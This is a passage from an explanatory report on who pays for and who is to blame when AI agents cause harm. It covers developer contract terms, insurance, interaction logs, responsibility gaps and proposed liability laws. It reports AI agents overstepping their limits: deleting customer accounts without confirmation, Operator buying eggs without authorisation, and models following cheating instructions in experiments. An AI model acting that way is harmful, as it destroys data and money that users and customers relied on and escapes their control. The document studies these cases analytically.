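Traffic rules also limit what a spoken command can reasonably mean. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to "stop here" and it stops in the middle of a busy junction, where another car hits it. The car followed the passenger's words, but any competent driver would have gone on to a safe place, so the company could hardly blame the passenger for not specifying a legal one. A firm's customer database has no equivalent of the traffic code, so unless the firm writes its own rules, the agent has less guidance for interpreting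 "clear out".

McGee had 11 seconds to see the junction, and a car at 62 mph can't pause to ask what its driver wants. Some agents act just as fast, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed, and the user may have no chance to intervene once they start. But an agent can usually wait before it starts. Leaving inactive accounts alone until the morning endangers nobody, so a developer has much less excuse than a carmaker for a product that acts first and leaves the user to catch the mistake.

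## How contracts, insurance and records shift the loss

The percentages of fault a jury assigns don't always determine who finally pays. A business that uses an AI agent has usually accepted the developer's terms of service, which can move much of the loss back to it. The business or the developer may also have insurance. The outcome of any dispute between them depends on what records survive.

### What customers agree to

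OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make customers responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf. Customers must also provide suitable oversight, which includes "setting clear instructions and appropriate limits". An employee who types "clear out the inactive customer accounts" arguably puts their employer in breach of that term. The contract requires clear instructions even though OpenAI, in its Model Spec, expects its models to cope with vague ones.

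Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for all "Actions" that Claude takes for them, and they acknowledge that these may not "operate as you intended". That wording closely fits cases where an agent follows an instruction literally but not as the user meant it. Microsoft also uses "Actions" for automated tasks that Copilot performs at a user's request, and Office Watch reports that individual users are responsible for those too.

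The developers also limit how much a customer can recover. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and its *Service Specific Terms* set a lower cap for beta products. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business contract also has a 12-month cap, with exceptions that include gross negligence. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that the version dated January 1, 2026 has one too.

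Suppose the firm pays $300 a month for its agent and wants to recover the $40,000 it spent rebuilding its records.

| Terms | Cap on the developer's liability | Most the customer could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | $3,600 |
| Anthropic, business, beta product | The lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees | $1,000 |
| OpenAI, business | 12 months' payments, with exceptions | $3,600, unless an exception applies |
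| Anthropic, consumer paying $20 a month | The greater of six months' fees and $100 | $120 |

The firm might not get even $3,600 from Anthropic, because the commercial terms exclude indirect losses and mention lost data as an example. The firm could reply that the cost of rebuilding its records is a direct loss. The clause can be read either way, and courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. But Anthropic's terms treat neither side as the drafter, so the firm would find it harder to rely on that rule.

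OpenAI's one useful promise to business customers in the 2025 version was that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation stated that the agent always asks before deleting records, the firm could sue for breach of contract without proving carelessness, though the cap would still apply.

### How an indemnity can undo a verdict

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability to someone else. Anthropic promises to cover its business customers when a third party claims that their use of its services infringes intellectual property. This indemnity would not cover customers' claims against the firm over the deleted accounts, because those claims don't involve intellectual property.

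The firm's promise to Anthropic is much more relevant, because the firm must cover third-party claims related to its "Inputs", which include the employee's instruction. The liability cap doesn't limit what the firm owes under this promise.

Suppose the firm's customers sue a developer that uses these terms, and the jury makes the developer pay $60,000 and the firm $30,000. If the developer can enforce the indemnity in full, the firm must reimburse the $60,000 and pays $90,000 in total. The verdict against the developer still helps the customers, who can collect from the developer if the firm runs out of money, but it doesn't reduce the firm's loss.

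The firm would have a reasonable defence, because the indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from the developer's own violation of law or breach of the agreement. California law governs these contracts for most customers outside Europe, and California courts have traditionally wanted clear wording before they make one party pay for another's active negligence. The firm would argue that the claim arises from the missing confirmation step, not from what its employee typed.

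An arbitrator, rather than a jury, would probably decide that argument, because Anthropic and its business customers agree to go to private arbitration if they can't settle a dispute within 45 days. Arbitrators' decisions often stay confidential, so even if many firms bring such claims, the public may learn little about how carefully a business has to word its instructions.

The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the AI model. Its model bill would void such terms.

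### Whom the terms bind

A developer's liability cap binds the firm that accepted its terms, but not the firm's customers, who never agreed to them. The customers still need a valid claim, which may be difficult when they have lost only money. A physically injured hospital patient is in a better position and could recover full damages from the developer, even if the hospital's own claim was capped at $3,600.

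Courts won't enforce some terms even against people who accepted them. California's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. California courts also generally refuse to enforce releases of liability for future gross negligence. A developer that had received hundreds of reports of accidental deletions and done nothing might be considered grossly negligent, but one that had merely left out a sensible confirmation step probably wouldn't.

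American courts can also reject a term as unconscionable, which usually means that one side had no real choice and the term is unreasonably harsh. A consumer who clicked "accept" has a better chance with this argument than a business does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive bars developers from using contracts to limit what they owe injured people under it. Anthropic warns that some of the liability limits in its consumer terms may not apply everywhere.

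### Purchases nobody meant to make

When an agent spends money, the user may turn first to a bank or card company. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. The *Washington Post* reporter Geoffrey Fowler had logged it into a grocery account, which gave it access to his payment information, but he had never authorised it to buy anything by itself. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask permission before irreversible steps such as purchases, but the safeguard failed.

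Fowler would have had trouble getting his money back by claiming the payment was unauthorised. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and transfers from personal bank accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer did not benefit. Consumers who give another person their card or passcode are generally responsible for that person's transfers until they tell the bank to stop allowing them.

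The Act doesn't mention AI agents. A court that treated Operator as a tool might conclude that Fowler made the purchase himself. If it compared Operator to a person instead, the bank could argue that Fowler had given Operator access. He could answer that he had shared a grocery login, not a card, but he also received the eggs.

The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use counts as authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who saves a card so that an AI agent can shop with it has probably given the agent some authority, even if the agent buys the wrong thing.

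Sometimes a user clearly authorised a payment but objects to how the agent made it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which summarises a law firm's analysis, gives the example of an agent told to reduce transaction costs, which might send a payment through an intermediary that exposes the user to regulatory trouble. Rules on unauthorised payments wouldn't help that user, who would have to claim against the developer or another company involved. The statutory right to undo some electronic errors may help with an ordinary mistaken order, but only in limited circumstances.

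### Signed instructions

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to provide better evidence of what a user approved through digitally signed records called "mandates". In the original design, a user who is present signs a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. A user who will be away signs an intent mandate beforehand, with instructions and limits for the agent. The signature makes later changes to the record detectable.

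The café owner wanted the usual case of 6 bags of coffee but got 60. At $10 a bag, the owner expected to pay $60 and owes $600. A cart mandate for "60 bags, $600" would be strong evidence against the owner. An intent mandate for "a case of coffee, up to $100" would be strong evidence for the owner, because the agent exceeded the limit.

An intent mandate for "a case of coffee" with a $1,000 limit would prove what the owner signed, but not which size of case the owner meant, since both fit those words. It might even weaken the owner's position, because the supplier could point to a signed instruction that covers the larger order. Mandates are therefore better at resolving disputes over forged or altered orders than over ambiguous ones, unless the user signs the final details.

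### Which insurance might pay

The firm may have several insurance policies, none of which covers most of its loss. Its general liability policy covers bodily injury and property damage, but the standard American wording doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. Cyber insurance may pay to restore data, but some policies cover only attacks, not mistakes by the firm's own software. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers clients' financial losses from a company's faulty services, so it is more likely to help the developer.

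The prepaid balances are particularly difficult to insure, because an insurer could reasonably call them ordinary debts the firm owed anyway. The $40,000 cost of rebuilding the records is easier to insure. Many liability policies also exclude obligations that a business takes on by contract, so the firm may have no cover for its indemnity to the developer.

Insurers have started to exclude AI more explicitly. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced a broad exclusion for some policies covering directors and professional mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, added optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. If a hospital's insurer adopted one of these exclusions, the hospital could lose cover for a patient's injury because an AI agent, rather than a clerk, had deleted the allergy records.

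Other insurers see an opportunity to fill this gap. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. This cover suits a customer service agent whose error rate rises from 5% to 15% better than it suits the case of the deleted accounts, because an agent can misread one instruction disastrously while performing about as well overall as the insurer expected.

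### Should cover be compulsory?

Compulsory insurance would help most when the liable party can't pay. If the firm were insolvent, for example, an insurer could pay its $30,000 share. Insurers can also reduce accidents by charging less to insure agents that keep backups and ask before deleting anything.

The main argument against insurance is that insurers can't yet price the risk well. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same agent and one in 1,000 loses $100,000 each year. Ignoring the insurer's costs, a premium of $100 per firm would cover the $1 million in total losses. But if an update makes the agent misread a common phrase and a tenth of the firms lose $100,000 each, the insurer owes $100 million. Copies of a model can all make the same mistake in the same week, unlike car accidents, which mostly happen independently.

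Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, suggest a narrower requirement as part of a plan for agents that operate inside people's online accounts. Under their "certified delegation", a platform such as an online shop couldn't refuse an agent merely because it is automated, provided the agent had passed a review of its security, permissions and record-keeping. High-risk providers might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. Low-risk agents would be exempt, but someone would still have to find an insurer for the others.

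Certification would also require agents to get separate confirmation for especially risky actions, including deleting important data. Permission to compare products wouldn't allow an agent to buy one. Zhang and Xu would make the provider responsible for acts outside the user's authorisation and for unsafe automation under its control. Account holders would be responsible for fraudulent instructions, deliberate misuse and knowingly overriding required warnings.

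The account holder's list doesn't include honest but careless wording. The employee who typed "clear out" would therefore fare better under the proposal than under the developers' current terms, although Zhang and Xu present this division only as a possibility. Their economic model compares options for who should control access to accounts, and they acknowledge that it doesn't produce a single liability rule. Their simulations use illustrative numbers, so they can't show how much certification would reduce actual losses.

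### What an interaction log can prove

A good interaction log can settle many of the facts about the deleted accounts. It would contain the employee's exact words, the standing instructions the model received, the command that selected every account with no login for 90 days, and the database's response. An arbitrator could then tell that the agent had misread the instruction rather than malfunctioned, because a malfunction such as a date error would appear as a mismatch between the 90-day rule and the accounts selected.

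The log is weaker evidence of what anyone meant. It proves that the employee typed "clear out", but the firm would need other evidence, such as old emails using the phrase for archiving, to prove what the employee meant. The command proves which reading the agent acted on but not why. The database's records are more reliable than the agent's account of what it did, because the agent doesn't write them.

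When an employee approves an action, the log should preserve the text on the screen and how long it was displayed. An entry reading "approved, 9:01" can't show whether the employee agreed to "clear out the accounts" or to "permanently delete 400 accounts holding $100,000". Zhang and Xu propose that certified agents record authorisations, access, times, confirmations, unusual outcomes and system responses. For ambiguous instructions, the records should also include the original wording and the interpretation the agent chose.

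### Who holds the log, and what if it is missing

The firm and the developer may each hold part of the record. According to OpenAI, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to view employees' content and usage logs. They may also be able to remove content, which gives the firm some control over evidence of its own employee's mistake. Anthropic may keep inputs, outputs and other usage data from models it designates as "Covered Models" for safety reviews, even if it agreed elsewhere to keep them for less time. Outsiders usually have none of these records and have to ask a court to order their disclosure.

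A firm could easily lose its evidence by accident. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI deletes a business customer's content within 30 days after their contract ends, with some exceptions. A firm that wants to cancel its subscription after the agent's deletion should therefore export its records first and tell the developer to keep its own records.

In American federal courts, the consequences of a missing log depend on why it is missing. If a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, and nobody can restore or replace them, the judge can order measures to repair any harm to the other side's case. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone expected a dispute normally brings no penalty.

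The federal rule covers only records that a party lost, so a developer could avoid the penalty by designing an agent that never stores approvals. A claimant could still argue that this design was careless, especially if the agent can permanently delete customer records. Zhang and Xu would address the problem more directly by making the provider responsible for failing to keep the required logs.

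## Who is morally to blame

An indemnity can make a firm pay for a developer's mistake without making the firm deserve the blame. Moral blame is a judgment about how someone behaved, and it can justify resentment, criticism or a demand for an apology. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), an influential article on machines that learn, gives the usual condition that people are responsible for an act only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between that act and others. Many philosophers would add that people can be to blame if they should have known the facts but didn't.

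### Control and knowledge in the deleted accounts

The employee who typed "clear out the inactive customer accounts" controlled the wording but very little after that, because the agent chose to delete the accounts and did so without asking. It is less clear what the employee knew. If it never occurred to them that the agent might delete anything, they don't meet the knowledge condition, unless they should have thought of it.

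A firm acts through people, so any blame for the permissions it gives an agent belongs to particular managers. The manager who let the agent delete records had full control over that decision and probably made it without time pressure. They couldn't have known that someone would type "clear out", but they knew that deletion is permanent and that busy people write hastily.

The developer's designers had similar control and better information, since they had probably seen tests or complaints in which the agent misread phrases like this one. They could have added a confirmation step. If they proposed one and an executive rejected it to make the product look faster, most of the developer's share of the blame belongs to that executive.

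The agent had the most immediate control. It chose to delete rather than archive, and it could have looked up the balances. Many philosophers think blame requires more than choosing an act and having access to the relevant facts; it also requires understanding why the customers' losses matter. Without that further requirement, the agent would be the main culprit.

### When vagueness deserves blame

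How much blame the employee deserves depends on why the instruction was vague. Suppose the employee joined the firm last month, had only ever heard "clear out" used to mean "archive", and didn't know that the agent could delete records. The employee made an innocent mistake, so although they may feel terrible and should probably apologise, it would be unfair to resent them.

The employee would be careless if they had watched a colleague lose records the week before by using the same phrase, then typed it anyway because it was nearly lunchtime. It would be reasonable to blame them for choosing to rush an instruction that affected other people's money, even if the danger didn't cross their mind and nobody can choose to have a thought.

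A sales director might instead suspect that the agent will delete the accounts, and know that the quarter's figures will look better without $100,000 in prepaid balances. The director types "clear out" rather than "delete", planning to say later that nobody ordered a deletion. The director is unsure what the agent will do only because they deliberately didn't ask. That seems about as bad as ordering the deletion, and considerably worse than carelessness.

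The interaction log would be the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the customers would need to know what the person had seen beforehand and stood to gain, and whether the person checked the result.

### Do people use vague goals to cheat?

The director is invented, but *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that many people behave similarly when the stakes are small. The researchers showed participants ten die rolls and paid them according to the numbers reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report them. Among those who used the program, the proportion who stayed honest depended on how they instructed it.

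| Method of reporting | How a participant could cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| Rules for the program | Specify a false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Choose a set of examples that included false reports | About 50% |
| A general goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

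A second study, in which 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar results.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can benefit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. This explanation fits the percentages, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers. Some participants may have assumed they were allowed to choose "maximize profit" because the dial offered it.

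The findings are weaker for instructions typed in ordinary language, where people asked for much less cheating than they did with the dial. When 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and an AI model, they asked for cheating in only about a quarter of them, with no clear difference between the two recipients. In another experiment, participants had to declare income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended AI models to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%.

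The AI models were more likely than the human agents to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. Across the two tasks, the humans followed roughly 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The models followed about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. All four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

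A director who gives a clerk a conveniently vague order risks the clerk refusing or asking what it means. If the director picks an AI agent because it won't do either, that choice is a further reason to blame the director.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Sometimes blame seems due but nobody meets the conditions for it. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and argued that learning machines make it unavoidable.

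The argument starts with ordinary machines. Operators can learn from the manual what a machine will do, so they accept responsibility by switching it on. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, people who burn down their house with a normal candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

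A machine that keeps learning after its sale has no fixed specification. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and adjusts its own program. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator didn't tell the lift to do this. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed since leaving the factory, and couldn't have prevented all such mistakes, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and doubts that society will give up such useful machines.

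*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents, pointing out that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But people seldom have complete control over the harm they cause, and partial control can be enough for blame when the remaining danger is obvious. A driver who speeds past a school, for example, can't control whether a child runs into the road, but is still to blame for hitting one who does.

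The lift also differs from many AI agents. If the developer finishes training a model before selling it, the model itself doesn't change in use, although its instructions and stored notes may. The developer can't predict every response, but it can test how often the model deletes things without asking.

### Can anyone close the gap?

One reply to Matthias is to trace the harm back to an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but they are to blame because they could have chosen not to drive. Similarly, someone at the developer chose to sell an agent that could delete records without asking, even though nobody there chose to delete the customers' accounts.

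Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but calls this a different point, though it is the main one in the case of the deleted accounts. Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't rule out an error by one of them. That standard seems too strict. A developer that knows its agent misreads one bulk deletion in 200 can deserve blame for leaving out a step that costs $1, even without knowing which deletion the agent will misread.

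Tracing blame back to an earlier choice works only if someone chose badly. Suppose everyone at the firm had understood a phrase in the same way, and the agent had interpreted it that way in every test the developer ran. The agent then finds a second meaning that no one had noticed. The employee reads a clear description of the action and approves it, honestly but mistakenly thinking it refers to test data. A flood destroys the backups that same night. It would be hard to find anyone who had behaved badly.

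People could fill the remaining gap by accepting responsibility in advance. The firm's managers, for example, might promise customers that they will answer for whatever the agent does. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) mentions a related proposal by Goetze, who argues that people can be vicariously responsible for an AI system because they are morally entangled with it. Parents take responsibility in a similar way when they apologise for a window their child has broken.

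Such a promise gives the customers someone who must explain, apologise and put things right, but it doesn't make that person guilty. A manager who took every precaution and then kept the promise deserves respect more than blame. The promise also has to be voluntary. Someone who clicks "accept" on terms that make users responsible for an agent's actions has made a contract, but hardly a moral commitment.

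Others, whom *The Accountability Horizon* calls deflationists, deny that there is a problem to solve and think existing institutions can deal with whatever uncertainty remains. They could use an example from Matthias, in which a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. If people can accept that outcome, they could presumably also accept it when a firm's AI agent causes harm.

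The difference may be that an AI agent appears to make a decision for which a human would deserve blame, so the victims look for a culprit. This would explain why blame seems due, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves it. The deflationists are probably right about cases in which everyone was careful. However, *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that no solution to the moral gap has won enough agreement to settle the matter.

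True responsibility gaps, where nobody is to blame for the harm, are probably rare when an agent takes an ambiguous instruction too literally. The danger is well known and the precautions are easy, so someone could usually have prevented the harm. A company that says nobody was at fault should therefore have to explain which precautions it took.

### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human protects the technology by taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

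Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators thought the reactor had too much cooling water and shut off pumps it needed. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, although the automatic safety system received that information. Managers had also not fixed a recurring pipe problem. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

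The certification rules for autopilots can have a similar effect. Elish discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the pilots are the only part of the system left to blame.

A confirmation step could do the same to an employee who approves a vaguely worded request when a manager has assigned them 200 requests to handle that day. The employee would have had real control only if they had the relevant facts, enough time to read them and the authority to refuse.

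Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it hadn't delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. After Three Mile Island, reporters wanted an explanation within days. Customers should therefore be wary of a firm that blames "human error" the morning after an AI agent deletes data.

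People can also use the concept to excuse too much. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Sometimes the nearest human really was careless, even if others were too.

### Who gets the blame when a human and a machine both fail

*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that people tend to be lenient toward machines when a human shares control of a car. Participants considered hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. In each car, one driver was in charge and another was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

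When both drivers made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine. In the first study, with 786 participants, humans scored about 17 points higher than machines on a 100-point scale that combined blame and causal responsibility. For the same mistake, a machine driver scored 68 when its backup was another machine but 57 when its backup was a human. Across five studies, humans scored between about 3 and 17 points higher than machines, so the evidence for a difference is stronger than the evidence that it is large.

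Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, has suggested that the public, and perhaps the courts, may be too lenient with carmakers as a result. The Miami verdict, which assigned McGee 67% of the fault, fits this pattern. But McGee was speeding and reaching for his phone, so the jurors might have blamed him just as much without any bias.

In Carro and Lagnado's first hacking experiment, by contrast, participants blamed the AI far more than the user. This may be because the human driver in the car studies had a duty to watch the road, while the user in the hacking story had no supervisory role. If so, a confirmation step might increase the blame users receive, even if it gives them very little control.

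### Blaming the AI itself

The agent picked the harmful option and could have checked the balances, so blaming it isn't absurd. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that society could hold some AI agents culpable without first deciding whether they are conscious. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities can assign separately where useful. Courts already do something similar with ships, which they can seize and sell when the owner is out of reach. An AI agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers might keep running after its owner is gone, and its victims might then have no one else to pursue.

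Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, warns against automatically looking for a human scapegoat, because there may be no traceable link between an agent's decision and any particular person. Burgess assigns responsibility to whoever makes the last choice about whether to accept what others provide. On this view, an agent that acts on a language model's suggestion is responsible for doing so, because it didn't have to act on it. Burgess imagines that people might come to treat AI agents like minors, and later like responsible individuals.

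But the last one to choose isn't always the most to blame. A courier who unknowingly delivers a poisoned cake could have refused the job, yet the poisoner deserves the blame. Burgess also holds that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it, so even under this theory the firm couldn't escape responsibility by blaming its software.

*Operational Agency* starts from the view that AI systems lack consciousness and culpability. It uses an agent's behaviour as evidence about the people responsible for the agent. If the agent predicted that customers would lose money and had no safeguard to stop it, that would count against its designers.

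A common argument against blaming AI is that blame is addressed to someone who can feel guilty and make amends. The PocketOS agent wrote a confession after deleting the company's data, but a model can generate an apology without feeling remorse. Taking money from an agent would compensate its victims, but that isn't the same as blaming it, since an insurance fund also compensates victims without being blamed.

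People who think AI can be blamed can reply that an agent doesn't have to feel guilt to deserve blame. People blame remorseless criminals, often more harshly than others. On this view, blame depends on whether someone can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and AI agents can already discuss such reasons and sometimes change what they do in response. The two sides disagree about what blame requires and about what is happening inside the model, and neither question has an agreed answer.

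Blaming the agent could disadvantage the customers by drawing attention away from the managers and designers who can prevent the next deletion. That is a good practical reason to keep investigating those people, but it doesn't prove that the agent is blameless.

### A formula for responsibility

Juries have to guess at percentages of fault, so a formula that produced them would be useful. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that gives each cause of an outcome a score:

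Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that party's act. Anyone who didn't cause the outcome scores 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes and the loser 5, any one of the winner's supporters could have reversed the result by voting differently. No one else's vote has to change, so k is 0 and each of them scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people must switch sides before one person's vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

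These scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. They total 6 for the six winning voters in the close election and 11/6 for the eleven voters in the unanimous election.

The deleted accounts give the same result. Suppose the employee could have prevented the loss by typing "archive", and the developer could have prevented it by adding a confirmation step. The vague order and the missing step were then both necessary for the loss, so k is 0 for each party and both score 1.

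| What the loss required | k for each party | Each party's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague order and a missing confirmation step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A vague order, a missing step and a missing backup, each due to a different party | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Either of two identical orders, sent by two employees at the same moment | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

If a jury divided each score by the total, the employee and the developer would each get 50% of the responsibility, which would treat a moment's inattention as being as serious as a deliberate design decision. The shares would also depend on how many causes the jury counted. The customers would have kept their accounts if they had logged in, so their inactivity also scores 1. Counting it would assign them a third of the responsibility for losing their own money.

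In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) offers a partial solution by considering only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. If leaving an account alone for 90 days is more normal than logging in, the customers' inactivity scores 0. But the developer could likewise argue that agents without confirmation steps are normal in its industry. Halpern acknowledges that a modeler could make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal.

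Halpern also calls the formula naive and considers replacing it with 1/2^k, which would reduce each voter's score in the unanimous election from 1/6 to 1/32. That wouldn't help distinguish the employee from the developer, because both formulas equal 1 when k is 0.

The formula partly reflects how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game that involved counting triangles. The formula predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than either a simple test of whether one player's answer had changed the outcome or a measure of how far each player's count was from the right number.

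### Blame and belief

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, because someone can cause harm without having had any reason to expect it. For each situation the party thought possible before acting, they multiply the party's responsibility in that situation by the probability the party gave it, then add up the results.

They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle is live. After they all fire, the marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance of having the live bullets.

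Suppose the employee thought there was a 1% chance that the agent would delete the accounts. The employee's responsibility would be 1 if the agent deleted them and 0 if it didn't, so the degree of blame is 0.01. But perhaps the firm had told its staff that the agent treats one in five such instructions as an order to delete. An employee who had paid attention would have put the chance at 20%, so the degree of blame would be 0.2.

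Chockler and Halpern allow for both calculations. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if it depends on what the doctor believed, but high if it depends on what the doctor should have learned from the medical literature. The second calculation matters for people like the sales director, who could otherwise reduce their blame by avoiding information.

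The developer's blame score depends heavily on how one describes the harm. If its agent misreads one in 200 bulk deletion instructions, the developer's blame for the loss at this particular firm is only 0.005. But if customers give 10,000 such instructions, the developer should expect about 50 mistakes. Its blame for at least one customer losing records is then close to 1, assuming that a confirmation step would have caught every mistake. The second description seems fairer, because the developer made one design decision for all its customers.

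The measure also leaves out intentions, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. A careless employee and a scheming director who both expected a 20% chance of deletion would get the same score, even though only the director hoped for the deletion.

### What experiments can show about deserved blame

Experiments on blame measure people's opinions, which can be wrong. Participants rated a machine's mistake as less serious when its backup was a human, although a human backup doesn't make the mistake less serious. Their answers are useful for predicting how juries might behave and for finding biases that a judge could warn jurors about, but they can't settle whether a driver or a designer deserves blame, which depends on moral arguments.

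The cheating experiments have a different limitation, because they measure temptation in a group. Most participants who set a goal for the program cheated, but they did it for a few cents, and no identifiable person lost money. It doesn't follow that most office workers who write vague instructions hope for something dishonest. Delegation can also improve people's behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which delegating to artificial agents made people more prosocial in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

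The research by Köbis and colleagues makes it more believable that someone would choose the words "clear out" for deniability. To show that the sales director did so, the customers would need evidence about the director, such as an email asking a colleague whether the agent would wipe the balances.

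## Proposed liability rules for AI agents

If the firm can honour the $100,000 in prepaid balances, its customers lose nothing and don't need a new law. If it can't because it is close to bankruptcy, they will want the money from the developer. Their claim would probably fail under current American law, because they lost only money and had no contract with the developer. Some of the rules that legislators and researchers have proposed would make the developer pay, while others would protect it or wouldn't apply to the deleted accounts.

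None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both take this view. Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

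The White House's policy framework, published in March 2026, is in some tension with that. According to The Fulcrum's summary, the framework recommends that developers not be held responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability. Giving a vague instruction probably isn't misuse, but a developer sued over the deleted accounts would argue that it is.

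Some critics of AI companies also think existing law is useful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI providers. He thinks consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, praised the flexibility of the common law at a Senate hearing on September 30. But Ohm also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

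Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and yet "no one could be liable under current law."

The main difficulty is proving intent, which the federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. A prosecutor could argue that someone who ran a powerful model with its safeguards switched off was reckless, but that argument is untested too. American law also holds companies responsible for crimes their employees commit at work, but Tech Policy Press points out that this requires a human with a guilty mind, and an AI agent isn't an employee.

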